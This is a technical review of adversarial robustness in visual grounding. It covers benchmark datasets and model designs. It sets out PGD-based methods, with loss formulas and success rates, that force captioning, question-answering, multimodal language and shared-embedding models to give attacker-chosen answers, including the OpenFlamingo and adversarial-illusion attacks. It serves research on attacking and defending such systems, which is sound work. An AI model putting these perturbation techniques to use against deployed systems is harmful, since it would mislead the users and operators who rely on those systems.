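# Adversarial robustness of visual grounding: attacks on the matching of words to image regions

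## How systems match words to image regions and how they are attacked

Visual grounding is the task of finding the part of an image that a phrase in ordinary language refers to. A grounding system takes an image and a phrase and returns a location, usually a rectangle called a bounding box. Robots that follow spoken requests need this ability, as do image editors that change only the object a user names. An attacker can make a system return the wrong location by altering the image very slightly, rewording the phrase or tampering with the training data. Adversarial robustness is how reliably a system gives correct answers under such attacks.

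A photograph 1,000 pixels wide and 600 high shows a desk with an open laptop in the middle, a red cup to its left and a blue cup to its right. Each cup is 100 pixels wide and 120 high. For the phrase "the cup left of the laptop", the correct answer is a box around the red cup. An ordinary object detector, which sorts objects into a fixed list of categories, would mark both cups but could not use the phrase to choose between them.

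### The task and its test sets

In the standard form of the task, called referring expression comprehension (REC), a system picks out the one object that a phrase describes. Qiao, Deng and Wu (2020), in their survey *Referring Expression Comprehension*, explain that REC is difficult because the system first sees the phrase at test time, whereas a detector's categories are set before training. The system must also use the phrase to tell the object from others of the same kind. They use "visual grounding" only for a related task, locating every noun phrase in a sentence. Later papers, such as *Visual Position Prompt for MLLM based Visual Grounding* (2025), also count REC as visual grounding, which is now the common usage.

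Most tests use three datasets, RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg. All three take photographs from MS COCO, Microsoft's collection of everyday scenes, and favour images with several objects of the same category. *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* (Yu, Poirson and colleagues, 2016) describes how people produced the phrases. For RefCOCO and RefCOCO+, pairs of players played a game. One player saw an image with an outlined object and wrote a phrase for it. The other saw the phrase and the image without the outline, then clicked, and both scored if the click landed on the object. RefCOCO players could use any words, but RefCOCO+ players could not use location words, so they had to describe appearance. For RefCOCOg, one group of paid workers wrote descriptions instead, a second group clicked, and a description entered the dataset only if the click hit its object. On the desk photograph, a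 RefCOCO player might write "cup on left", a RefCOCO+ player "red cup", and a RefCOCOg worker "a red cup standing next to an open laptop".

| Dataset | Expressions | Objects | Images | Mean words | Same-category objects per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 142,209 | 50,000 | 19,994 | 3.61 | 3.9 |
| RefCOCO+ | 141,564 | 49,856 | 19,992 | 3.53 | 3.9 |
| RefCOCOg | 85,474 | 54,822 | 26,711 | 8.43 | 1.63 |

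These counts come from Yu and colleagues. Other papers give different totals for RefCOCOg. Qiao and colleagues give 104,560 expressions, and *Visual Position Prompt for MLLM based Visual Grounding* gives 95,010. The survey gives 85,474 as the size of the training split, and adding the 9,536 validation pairs makes exactly 95,010, so the numbers conflict less than they appear to. The dataset also has two versions, called "google" and "umd", and accuracy figures on RefCOCOg are comparable only if the papers used the same version. RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ each have two test splits, testA with phrases about people and testB with phrases about everything else.

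Scoring uses intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. An answer counts as correct if its IoU with the true box exceeds 0.5. Recent work such as *Learning Structured Visual Compositional Representations for Weakly Supervised Referring Expression Comprehension* (2026) still applies this old rule. Suppose a system finds a red cup 100 pixels wide but places its box 25 pixels too far right. The IoU is 0.6, so the answer is correct. At 40 pixels the IoU drops to 0.43, and the answer counts as wrong, just as a box around the blue cup would. A fall in accuracy under attack therefore doesn't show whether the system chose another object or only shifted its boxes by about a third of the object's width.

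A high score on clean images does not prove that a model used the words. Qiao and colleagues report evidence that picking the most prominent foreground object does far better than chance on the real-image datasets, and they cite work by Cirik and colleagues in which REC models beat random guessing with the image alone. Because such a model does little matching of words to regions, an attack could ruin its accuracy without disrupting that matching.

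### Where the match happens

Older REC systems match words to regions in a separate stage. An object detector first proposes tens or hundreds of boxes, then a second network scores how well each box fits the phrase, and the system picks the box with the highest score. This scoring is the association step. Researchers can test it separately from the detector by giving the second network human-drawn boxes. In the survey's tables, MAttNet, a two-stage system from 2018, reached 85.65% on RefCOCO's validation split with human-drawn boxes and 76.65% with boxes from a detector, so roughly nine points of error came from the boxes rather than the matching. One-stage systems skip the proposals and predict a box directly from combined image and text features. They run about ten times faster, but they have no separate matching stage on which to make that comparison. Four designs now matter most for the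 attack literature, and they differ in where the association takes place.

The simplest is a shared embedding. Its best-known form is CLIP, which Radford and colleagues (2021) presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. One encoder turns an image into a vector, a separate encoder turns a text into a vector, and a linear projection carries each into a common space. The training data were 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768. In each batch training pushed up the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the true pairs and pushed down that of all the wrong pairings. To ground a phrase $t$, a system can embed every candidate region $r$ and take the one closest to the phrase:

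$$r^* = \arg\max_r \cos\big(f(r),\, g(t)\big)$$

where $f$ is the image encoder and $g$ the text encoder. OWL-ViT builds a detector on this principle. As Chhipa, De and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors*, it drops the layer that pools the whole image into one vector and attaches small classification and box-prediction heads to the individual output tokens, each of which can then stand for an object. The association is one visible number per region, and it arises only after both encoders have finished. Until then no word has had any influence on the image features.

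In a fusion encoder, the words interact with the image patches earlier. ALBEF, the model that Li, Selvaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Align before Fuse*, has a 12-layer image encoder and a 6-layer text encoder, followed by a 6-layer multimodal encoder with cross-attention in every layer. In cross-attention, each text token assigns a weight to every image patch and takes in the weighted mix of patch features. Ideally, the vector for "laptop" ends up containing mostly features of the laptop. A two-way classifier then estimates whether the image and text belong together. During training, ALBEF also computes a CLIP-like similarity between the outputs of its image and text encoders before fusion, so it scores the match at two depths. Neither score gives a location, so researchers trace the matching score back to the image with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to show which patches raised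 it. The association between words and regions is spread over the attention weights of six layers, and these weights are a less reliable guide than they look. Qiao and colleagues point out that the datasets usually have no annotation of where attention should fall, so nothing in training guarantees that it falls in the right place.

Grounding DINO is a language-guided detector, and it mixes text into the detection process at three points. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding DINO*, started from DINO, a Transformer-based detector with fixed categories, and added a text encoder. Their reason for not leaning on CLIP was that CLIP learned from whole images with whole captions, and earlier work had found it weaker at pairing texts with regions. The image and text features first enter a feature enhancer of six layers. In each layer the image features attend to one another, the text features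 do the same, and then cross-attention runs in both directions, image to text and text to image. Language-guided query selection follows. The enhanced image features form a matrix $X_I$ with more than 10,000 rows, one per image token, and the enhanced text features a matrix $X_T$ with fewer than 256. The model takes the dot product of every image token with every text token, keeps each image token's best value, and selects the 900 highest:

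$$I_{900} = \mathrm{Top}_{900}\Big(\max_{\text{text tokens}} X_I X_T^{\top}\Big)$$

The chosen positions initialize 900 queries, vectors that each come to describe one possible object. The last part, a cross-modality decoder, refines the queries in six layers. In each layer, the queries attend to one another, then to the image, then to the text. The dot product of each final query with each text token gives their match score, and a separate output gives the query's box. For REC, the answer is the box with the highest score.

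Grounding DINO therefore computes a final matching score, as CLIP does, but it also relates words to image regions in earlier steps. If the red cup is not among the 900 candidates kept, no later layer starts from it. Liu and colleagues removed the parts one at a time to measure how much each contributed. On LVIS, a detection benchmark with more than 1,000 categories, average precision without any LVIS training fell from 16.1 to 13.1 when they removed the fusion in the enhancer, and to 14.3 when they removed the text attention in the decoder. These tests used clean images with category names as text, so they show which parts carry language in normal use, but not which parts an attacker can most easily disrupt.

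How well the model chooses among similar objects also depends heavily on its training. Without any REC data, the small version of Grounding DINO scored 50.41% on RefCOCO's validation split, so it gets about half the phrases wrong before any attack. Including the three REC datasets in pre-training raised the score to 73.98%, and fine-tuning raised it to 89.19%. Without REC data, the model scored higher on RefCOCOg (67.46%), whose images contain fewer competing objects of the same category. This is consistent with the model finding the right kind of object but choosing poorly among several, though the datasets also differ in phrase length.

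A multimodal language model, meaning a language model that also accepts images, may have no list of regions to score. It receives the image and the phrase and writes the box as text. *Shikra* (2023) established a plain format of four ordinary numbers for the left, top, right and bottom edges, written as fractions of the image size with three decimals. The red cup becomes [0.100, 0.500, 0.200, 0.700] and the blue cup [0.800, 0.500, 0.900, 0.700], so changing two digits switches the answer from one cup to the other. *Kosmos-2* (2023) instead adds special location tokens to the vocabulary, and the prompts in *OCRBench v2* (2025), a test of text reading in images, ask for whole numbers from 0 to 1000. In all these formats, no single component matches words to regions. The matching happens somewhere in the layers that relate image tokens to text tokens, and it appears in the output only as the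 probability of the next piece of a coordinate. *Chain-of-Caption* (2026) makes part of the matching visible by first asking the model for a numbered list of objects, each with a description and a box, and then supplying that list as context along with the phrase. If the list already has a line for a red cup, much of the remaining work is reading the coordinates from that line.

### How an attacker changes the answer

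An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model fail. For images, "small" usually means that no pixel value changes by more than a fixed budget, written $\varepsilon$. Pixel values normally run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 allows each value to move up or down by as many as four steps, which a person will rarely notice. The budget doesn't limit how many values may change, so an attacker can adjust all 1.8 million in the desk photograph, which has 600,000 pixels with three colour values each.

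The standard way to spend the budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The attacker picks a loss $L$ that is large when the model errs, computes how $L$ changes with each pixel value, and moves every value one small step in the direction that raises it:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\big)\Big)$$

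Here $x$ is the clean image, $x^{k}$ the image after $k$ steps, $\theta$ the model's weights, $y$ the correct answer and $\alpha$ the step size. The sign function, $\mathrm{sgn}$, keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount. $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and the projection $\Pi$ clips any value outside the budget back to its edge. With a budget of 4/255 and steps of 1/255, a pixel value that keeps moving in the same direction reaches its limit in four steps. Further steps can adjust the other values in response. An older method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$.

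PGD became the default partly because repeated runs reach similar losses. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points inside the budget around individual images of handwritten digits and small photographs. The runs ended at many different perturbed images, but their final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better, so a network trained to withstand PGD would also withstand other gradient attacks. This training, in which the model learns from perturbed inputs paired with their correct answers, is called adversarial training. Their evidence came from image classifiers, so it does not show whether PGD's final losses would be as consistent on a grounding model, with its top-900 cut and many layers of attention.

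PGD uses gradients, and computing them requires the model's weights. An attack that uses the target's weights is called a white-box attack. Without them, an attacker can compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target (a transfer attack), or send the target many slightly different images and learn from its outputs (a query-based attack). White-box attacks can be much more effective. The best small-photograph classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 46% accuracy against a white-box attacker and 64% against attackers without its weights. Query-based attacks also depend on which outputs the system returns. A detector may return scores for many boxes, while a language model may return only the four coordinates of one box.

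Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, such as a box on the bare desk. A targeted attack requires a particular wrong answer, such as the blue cup, so the attacker lowers the loss for that answer instead of raising the loss for the right one. Targeted attacks are generally harder, and their success is stronger evidence that the attacker controls the model's answer, because a perturbation that merely scrambles the image is unlikely to select the blue cup every time. Papers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet the goal, but define success differently. A test of a defence also shows little unless the attacker knew about the defence and designed the attack around it.

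### Crossing a class boundary, changing the winner

Most of these attack methods were developed for classifiers with fixed labels. Such a classifier turns an image into a feature vector and compares it with a list of weight vectors, one per label, that stay fixed after training. These weights divide the feature space into areas that correspond to the labels. An attack alters the image so that its vector moves from one area to another, such as from "cup" to "bowl", and the label changes for anyone who submits the altered image.

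A grounding model has no single label to flip. Its answer depends on the phrase, and the attacker's aim is to change which region wins for that phrase. If $s(r,t)$ is the score of region $r$ for phrase $t$ and $r^*$ is the right region, the quantity to push below zero is the margin

$$m = s(r^*, t) - \max_{r \neq r^*} s(r, t)$$

The attacker can lower the red cup's score, raise the blue cup's, or do both. PGD runs as before, with $-m$ in place of the classifier's loss.

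A perturbation can cause this in two ways. It may damage the visual features so badly that the system no longer recognises the cups, and then its answers to nearly any phrase about the picture will suffer. Or it may leave the objects recognisable and disrupt only the pairing, so that the system still finds two cups and a laptop but matches the phrase to the wrong cup. One cannot tell these apart from accuracy on the attacked phrase alone, but testing other phrases helps. After the attack, one can ask for "the laptop" and "the cup right of the laptop", and check whether the boxes still fit closely around real objects.

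Some robustness tests assess only the features. Chhipa and colleagues ran OWL-ViT, Grounding DINO and a third detector, YOLO-World, on blurred, noisy and stylised images and on images with altered backgrounds, and found marked drops in performance. They supplied the list of categories present in each picture as text, so the models never had to use a phrase to tell one cup from another. The drops are therefore evidence about recognition under poor conditions. The same is true of the study's "adversarial" subset, which alters only the backgrounds.

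The separation is often not clean in open-vocabulary models, which accept any category a user types, because recognising a category and matching a phrase can be the same computation. Radford and colleagues describe CLIP's text encoder as generating the weights of a linear classifier from the words that describe the classes. Typing "a cup" and "a laptop" produces two vectors, which do the same job as the learned label weights in a fixed classifier. The table below gives invented similarity scores for the desk photograph.

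| Region | "a cup" | "a laptop" | "the cup left of the laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cup | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Blue cup | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Laptop | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Classification compares the entries in a row, such as the red cup's scores for "a cup" and "a laptop", while grounding uses the same encoders' scores but compares them down a column, such as the red and blue cups' scores for the long phrase. An attack that moves the red cup's vector towards "a laptop" changes its classification, and may well also lower its entry in the last column enough for the long phrase to be matched to the blue cup. This result could accurately be reported as either a misclassified object or a broken match. A subtler attack might raise only the blue cup's last entry, from 0.28 to 0.33, so that the phrase is matched to the wrong cup while both cups are still classified correctly.

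How far the two attacks merge depends on the detector's design. *HDINO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides current open-vocabulary detectors into those that use text vectors purely as classifier weights, such as T-Rex2 and YOLOE, and those that fuse text into the visual features, such as GLIP and Grounding DINO. In the first group, the image cannot affect the weights, so a perturbation can cause a wrong association only by changing the visual features. In Grounding DINO, the feature enhancer mixes image content into the text vectors before the final dot product, so a perturbed image can change both the visual features and the text vectors they are compared with.

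The strongest evidence that an attack has changed the matching, and not just recognition, is therefore a swap between two objects of the same category, such as two cups. A perturbation that only makes the system confuse cups with laptops gives it no particular reason to choose the blue cup over the other one. If the system draws a tight box around the blue cup and still finds the laptop when asked, the attack has changed the match without disrupting recognition. Even then, in a CLIP-style system the attack acts entirely through the image encoder, because the vector for the phrase is the same before and after the attack.

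## Early attacks that kept the regions and changed the words

By 2017 researchers could make image classifiers give almost any wrong label they chose, but it was unclear whether the same methods would work on systems with more parts. Lu and colleagues had just reported that images built to fool classifiers did not fool the best object detectors, so a system that finds an object before naming it might be harder to attack. Xu, Chen and colleagues tested that idea on three models in *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (2017), which was published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2018. One model draws boxes and describes what is in them. The other two answer questions about an image and use attention to weight its parts, and one also assembles a different network for each question. All three have to connect words to parts of an image, though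 none performs referring expression comprehension.

### One caption for every region

Johnson, Karpathy and Li (2015) introduced the box-drawing model, DenseCap, along with the task of dense captioning, in which a system finds the notable regions of an image and writes a short description of each. They used Visual Genome, a dataset of 94,000 images with 4.1 million captions, each tied to a region. DenseCap proposes 1,000 regions and ranks them by confidence. A convolutional network turns each region into a vector, and a recurrent network writes a caption from that vector one word at a time. The training loss has five terms, four for proposing regions and one for the captions.

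Xu and colleagues turned this loss into an attack. They kept the true regions $R_i$ of an image, replaced every caption with one target caption $C^t$, and searched for an altered image $x^*$ that minimises

$$L_{\text{DenseCap}}\big(x^*, \{(R_i, C^t)\}\big) + \lambda\, d(x^*, x)$$

where $d$ is the distance from the original image $x$ and $\lambda$ sets how much that distance counts. For the desk photograph, the attacker would supply the correct boxes for the two cups and the laptop, each labelled "a window on a building". Four terms of the loss then hold the boxes in their correct places while the fifth pulls every caption towards the window.

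They tested the attack on three sets of images from Visual Genome. One set paired 5 target captions with 1,000 images, another paired 1,000 target captions with 5 images, and a "gold" set held 100 images that DenseCap described correctly, each with a hand-picked irrelevant target. An attack counted as a success if at least one of the model's five most confident captions resembled the target, judged by a METEOR threshold of only 0.15. METEOR scores the overlap between two sentences from 0 to 1. By this standard, the attack worked on 99.65% of pairs in the first set and 97.24% in the second, and it failed on one gold image. All 17 failures in the first set had the same target, "white clouds in blue sky".

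The criterion is loose, since a caption that shares a few words with the target can pass and the model has five chances. Exact matches were rarer, but their rates were still high for sentences that had nothing to do with the pictures. For three of the five targets in the first set, the top caption matched the target word for word on more than half of the images. For every target, over 30% of the top-ranked captions matched exactly on average.

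The boxes stayed on real objects. In one altered image, DenseCap drew its boxes around plates and labelled them all as windows on a building. Xu and colleagues also altered a single photograph several times, each time towards a different target. In four of these images, the top box surrounded the same tree, but the captions described a person's head, a white plate, calm water and a keyboard. They showed this with examples and did not measure how far the boxes had moved.

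The intact boxes do not show that localisation resists attack, because the attackers chose to preserve them and earlier work had already fooled detectors. Proposing a region also requires much less than recognising its contents. A box can fit a plate closely even when the vector passed to the caption generator no longer resembles that of a plate. Calling a plate a window is therefore a recognition error inside a correct box. The attack did not swap two similar objects, which would have shown a changed match. It also gave every region the same caption, so it favoured none of them. If a grounding system scored regions by how well their captions fit a phrase, "a window on a building" would fit the cups and the laptop about equally well. Later attacks on models that output box coordinates redirect a phrase from one object to another.

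### Attention and modules under attack

The first question-answering model, MCB, won the 2016 challenge on the VQA dataset, a standard collection of questions about images. It uses one fixed network for all questions and merges image and text features by compact bilinear pooling. *Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling for Visual Question Answering and Visual Grounding* (2016) also applied this method to phrase localisation, where it improved accuracy, so the attacked design is closely related to a real grounding system. The second model, N2NMN, from *Learning to Reason* (2017), has a set of small neural modules, each suited to a sub-task, and predicts from the question which ones to use and how to connect them. To cause a wrong answer, an attacker has to fool whichever network the model assembles for that question, and Xu and colleagues thought this might offer some protection.

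Both models choose an answer from a fixed list. The attacker picks a question and a target answer $y^t$, leaves the question unchanged and alters the image to minimise

$$L(y^t) + \mathbf{1}[y^p \neq y^t]\,\big(\tau - L(y^p)\big) + 10\,\max(0,\ d - 18)$$

Here $L(y)$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to answer $y$, $y^p$ is the model's current most probable answer, and $\tau$ is a constant that keeps the second term from going negative. The first term raises the probability of the target, and the second lowers that of $y^p$ until the target becomes the most probable answer, when it disappears. The third term is zero until the root-mean-square change in pixel values, $d$, reaches 18, and then becomes large enough to keep $d$ within a limit of 20. This limit is generous, since a perturbation with a budget of 4/255 can't exceed a root-mean-square change of 4,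 though the perturbations found averaged less than 10.

| Test | MCB | N2NMN |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hand-picked cases, answer wrong but plausible | 100% | 100% |
| 6,000 question-answer pairs on each of 5 images | 94.67–95.15% | 94.25–96.15% |
| 10 question-answer pairs on 5,000 images | 9 pairs succeed on every image | 9 pairs succeed on every image |
| 100 answers that do not suit their questions, on 5 images | 7.8% | 4.6% |

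In the hand-picked cases, both models answered correctly before the attack and gave the attacker's answer every time after it, nearly always with a probability above 0.7. On the larger set, the module network did slightly worse than MCB on three of the five images and slightly better on the other two. It gave the target answers about as often as MCB but with less confidence, which Xu and colleagues took as a sign of somewhat greater robustness. These results show that neither attention nor a network assembled for each question is enough to stop an attacker who has the model's weights. The tests used only digital images, so they don't show how such models would respond to an altered object in front of a camera.

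Both models compute an attention map, a set of weights over parts of the image that depends on the question. Xu and colleagues compared the maps before and after the attack on three images. In one, both models had attended to a stop sign. After the attack, the weights moved to a nearby street sign, which the models identified as a one-way sign. In another, the weights moved from the rail tracks to windows that looked like a bus's. These shifts are the closest these experiments came to a grounding failure, because the models attended to a different, real part of the scene that happened to suit the wrong answer.

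Three chosen examples cannot show how often this happens. The attack loss scores only the final answer, not where the model attends, so the shift in attention might have caused the wrong answer or merely accompanied it. One could test this by restoring the original attention weights in the attacked model and checking whether the right answer returned, but Xu and colleagues did not report such a test.

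### Answers that the question rules out

The last row of the table shows the attack's one large failure. Xu and colleagues took 100 questions of five types, such as "what color" and "how many", and gave each a target answer from another type. The attack's success rate fell from about 95% to below 8%. They attribute this to the language prior, the tendency of a question-answering model to favour answers that went with similar questions in training, whatever the image contains. The attacker can change only the image, and for some questions no small change to it makes the model choose an unsuitable answer.

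The choice of image hardly mattered. In the test with 5,000 images, the attack on each model worked on every image for nine of the ten question-answer pairs and on none for the tenth. The pair that failed on N2NMN was "Who manufactured this plane?" with the answer "japan". On MCB, it was a question about why a girl stood in a room holding two objects, with the answer "playing wii". Both pairs came from the rarer half of the ten. Xu and colleagues also asked each model "What sport is this?" about 5,000 ordinary images and counted the answers. The attack could target any answer that appeared at least once and give it a probability above 0.1.

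This barrier limits an attacker's control over the answer more than it prevents damage. One failed attack was meant to make MCB answer "partly" to "What animal is next to the man?". The model's top answer afterwards was "yes", with a probability of 4.2%, followed by "middle" and "on wall". The model no longer named the animal, so the result would have counted as a success for an untargeted attack.

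The module network's lower confidence in target answers seems less reassuring given that it produced fewer distinct answers to the same question than MCB did. Xu and colleagues also found that it tended to give answers relevant to the question regardless of the image. A model that relies less on the image is harder to mislead by changing the image, but this is a poor kind of robustness for a system meant to answer questions about images.

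A language prior would probably help grounding little in the cases that matter most. It might keep a system from returning a laptop when the user asks for a cup. But if the user asks for "the cup left of the laptop" and the system returns the blue cup, the wrong answer is still a cup, just as "baseball" can be a wrong answer to a question about sport and still name a sport.

Newer models may not resist unsuitable answers. Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, attacked OpenFlamingo, a model that writes its answer freely instead of choosing from a list. They optimised one altered image over several prompts while adjusting the numerical form of those prompts to make the target answer harder to produce. The model then answered "metaphor" to 99% of questions about specific images and "too late" to 95%. The more sensible answer "not sure" succeeded less often, at 86%.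 Their limit of 16/255 keeps the root-mean-square change to the image at or below 16, so a larger limit does not explain the difference from the earlier result. The model, the form of its answers and the attack method all differed, and any of these might explain it.

### Wrong words from changed features

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017, published 2018) found a similar result in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* for ordinary captioning, where a model describes the whole image in one sentence. Their attack, Show-and-Fool, targeted Show-and-Tell, a convolutional network followed by a recurrent one. For each of 1,000 images, the target was a caption the model had written for another image, and the attack made the model produce that caption exactly in 95.8% of cases. When the caption only had to include one to three chosen keywords, the attack succeeded in 96.0%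 to 97.5% of cases. Many of the altered images also misled a second captioning model, which used attention, and in the examples shown its attention no longer fell on the appropriate objects.

Chen and colleagues then attacked only the convolutional network, using two standard methods for attacking classifiers. Both changed the network's label every time. Yet the caption contained a word for the new label, or for a broader category that includes it, in only 34.5% of cases with one method and 22.4% with the other. This seems to suggest that the attack must deal with the language part directly.

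In *Mimic and Fool*, Chaturvedi and Garain (2019) changed a black image until its convolutional features matched those of a chosen photograph, without using any caption or question. Show-and-Tell then gave the changed image the photograph's caption, word for word, in 74.0% of cases. N2NMN gave the photograph's answer for 87.1% of image-question pairs, excluding those where the original black image already produced it. The changed images looked like noise. When they started from a natural photograph instead and kept it recognisable, the rates fell to 56.9% and 72.8%.

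The two findings are compatible because a label retains only a small part of what the features contain, while the language part uses all of them. Together, they make every success rate above harder to interpret. If copied features are enough to produce another image's words, wrong words do not show that an attack disrupted the matching of words to regions, because the language part may have worked normally on features that no longer described the picture.

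Whether an attack transfers to another model also seems to depend on the image features. Most of these attacks needed the target's full weights, but Xu and colleagues also tried their hand-picked images on the model they had not attacked. Of 100 images made for MCB, 79 also fooled N2NMN, and 60 of 100 did so in the other direction. They attributed this to both models taking their image features from the same pre-trained network, ResNet-152. The captioners in Chen and colleagues' transfer test also shared a network design. When Chaturvedi and Garain passed Show-and-Fool images to a captioner with a different feature network, it produced only 11 distinct captions, all of which suited the visible picture. Today's grounding systems use other image encoders instead of these feature networks, so the 2017 success rates are no substitute for tests on current models.

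## Attacks on shared image-text embeddings

Chaturvedi and Garain needed another photograph to make a captioner produce that photograph's caption, because they copied its features. An attacker doesn't need one with a shared embedding, where images and texts are vectors in the same space. The attacker can write any sentence and push an image's vector towards the sentence's vector. The match score is a single cosine, so one can calculate how far the image's vector has to move before the system picks a different text.

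### What contrastive training rewards

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, write the image-to-text half of CLIP's training loss for a batch of $N$ pairs as

$$\mathcal{L}_{I \to T} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i \cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the vectors of the $i$-th image and its text. All vectors have length one, so the dot product equals the cosine. The loss is small when each image scores higher with its own text than with the others. A second half compares each text with all the images in the same way.

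The temperature $\tau$ is a learned number that ended at 1/100 in CLIP, and dividing scores by it magnifies small differences. If the right text scores 0.05 higher than a wrong one, its probability is $e^5$, or about 148, times as high. With a difference of 0.2, the factor is about 485 million. Once a true pair outscores every wrong pair by 0.2, its training loss is close to zero, even in a batch of 32,768, and the loss is almost the same whether the pair's own score is 0.9 or 0.3.

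### When the choice flips

Let $v$ be an image's vector, $t$ the text it currently matches and $t'$ another text. The system prefers $t$ as long as the margin $v\cdot(t-t')$ is positive. An attack changes $v$ by some amount $\Delta$, and the other text wins when $(v+\Delta)\cdot t' > (v+\Delta)\cdot t$. Rearranging gives

$$\Delta\cdot(t'-t) > v\cdot(t-t')$$

The left side measures how far the image's vector has moved in the direction from the old text to the new one. Movement at right angles to that direction does not affect the choice. The shortest change that can flip the choice has length equal to the margin divided by $\lVert t'-t\rVert$, the distance between the two texts. Rescaling the new vector to length one multiplies both scores by the same number, so the same text still scores higher.

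In an example with invented numbers, "a cup" is $t=(0,1,0)$, "a laptop" is $t'=(0,0,1)$, and a picture of the red cup is $v=(0.95,\,0.25,\,0.18)$, whose length is almost exactly one. The picture scores 0.25 with "a cup" and 0.18 with "a laptop", a margin of 0.07. The attacker adds $\Delta=(0,\,-0.04,\,0.04)$. Its dot product with $t'-t$ is 0.08, which exceeds the margin, and the scores become 0.21 and 0.22. The picture now matches "a laptop", although its vector has turned by only about three degrees. Adding 0.5 to the first coordinate would be a much larger change, but the picture would still match "a cup", because the two texts do not differ in that coordinate.

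### The gap between images and texts

The first coordinate in the example represents the modality gap. Liang and colleagues used this term for their finding that CLIP puts images and texts in two completely separate regions of the space. For 5,000 captioned photographs from MS COCO, the centres of the two regions were 0.82 apart. That distance alone limits the average cosine of the true pairs to at most 0.66, and any mismatch between individual images and their captions lowers it further, so even a correct caption is only weakly aligned with its picture.

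Liang and colleagues traced the gap to the encoders' random weights before training. A deep network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and two encoders with different random weights start with different cones. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, explained why training does not then bring the cones together. The loss is already close to zero when every vector is nearer to its true partner than to any other vector across the gap. Under their assumptions, training ends with a constant offset between the groups, at right angles to the differences within each group. Other researchers blame too little training or flawed training data, according to *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025).

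Chowers and colleagues found that closing the gap by shifting all the text vectors made the models' answers more stable under random noise, coarse rounding of the vectors and rephrased texts, with no loss of accuracy. Their main experiments did not include an adversarial attack on the image, and the flip condition suggests that the shift would not help against one. Moving every text by the same vector leaves both $t'-t$ and the margin $v\cdot(t-t')$ unchanged, so the attacker needs the same $\Delta$.

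In real models, the texts differ somewhat along the gap. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, found that in CLIP and SigLIP (a similar model with a different loss) one direction accounts for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the image and text centres. When they subtracted the images' average position along this direction, 27% of class predictions changed and accuracy fell from 60.7% to 58.7%. An image's position along the gap can therefore affect which text the model matches to it.

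### Adversarial illusions

Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, turned the shared space into a general method of attack. The attacker takes an image $x$ and any target text $y_t$, and uses PGD to find a perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

$$1-\cos\big(\theta_{\text{image}}(x+\delta),\ \theta_{\text{text}}(y_t)\big)$$

where the two $\theta$s are the encoders. The altered image, which they call an adversarial illusion, looks like the original to a person but has nearly the vector of the chosen text. Each illusion is made for one image, unlike a universal perturbation, which works on many.

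Their main targets were ImageBind and AudioCLIP. Both extend CLIP models to sound, and ImageBind also handles several other kinds of input, including thermal images. They randomly chose a target label for each of 100 ImageNet photographs and ran PGD for 7,500 steps. An attack succeeded if the target became the closest label.

| Pair | ImageBind: similarity | ImageBind: success | AudioCLIP: similarity | AudioCLIP: success |
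|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and its true label | 0.29 | – | 0.14 | – |
| Image and target, before the attack | 0.09 | 0% | 0.07 | 1% |
| Image and target, budget 1/255 | 0.57 | 93% | 0.36 | 90% |
| Image and target, budget 4/255 | 0.87 | 100% | 0.65 | 100% |
| Image and target, budget 16/255 | 0.96 | 100% | 0.78 | 100% |

With a change of one step per pixel value, the false pairs were already about twice as similar as the true ones. At 16/255, the false pairs reached a similarity of 0.96 in ImageBind, while the true pairs averaged 0.29. Zhang and colleagues concluded that an attacker can bring an image closer to an unrelated text than any natural pair is. They report success rates above 99% at standard budgets on zero-shot tasks, in which a system sorts inputs into categories it was not specifically trained to recognise. The gap between images and texts evidently does not prevent these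 attacks. Ordinary photographs land in the image region, but contrastive training does not stop an unusual input from landing among the texts.

Changing the classification did not require such high similarity. On average, the target's score started about 0.20 below the true label's, and the strongest attacks raised it by more than four times that amount.

### Why the attacker need not know the task

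In a system built on one of these encoders, the encoder turns the input into a vector, and a second component uses the vector to classify, search, draw or write. If that component receives nothing else, it cannot distinguish an illusion from the target text, because the two vectors are nearly the same. The attacker can therefore compute the illusion from the encoder alone, without knowing what the second component does.

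Zhang and colleagues tested this with BindDiffusion, which generates a picture from an ImageBind vector. An ordinary image classifier assigned the attacker's label to 64% of the pictures generated from illusions, but the correct label to only 42% of those generated from clean photographs, so BindDiffusion reproduced the attacker's content more reliably than real content. The same classifier correctly labelled 77% of the illusions themselves, compared with 85% of the clean photographs. The objects in the illusions therefore remained recognisable, and the damage was largely specific to ImageBind's encoder.

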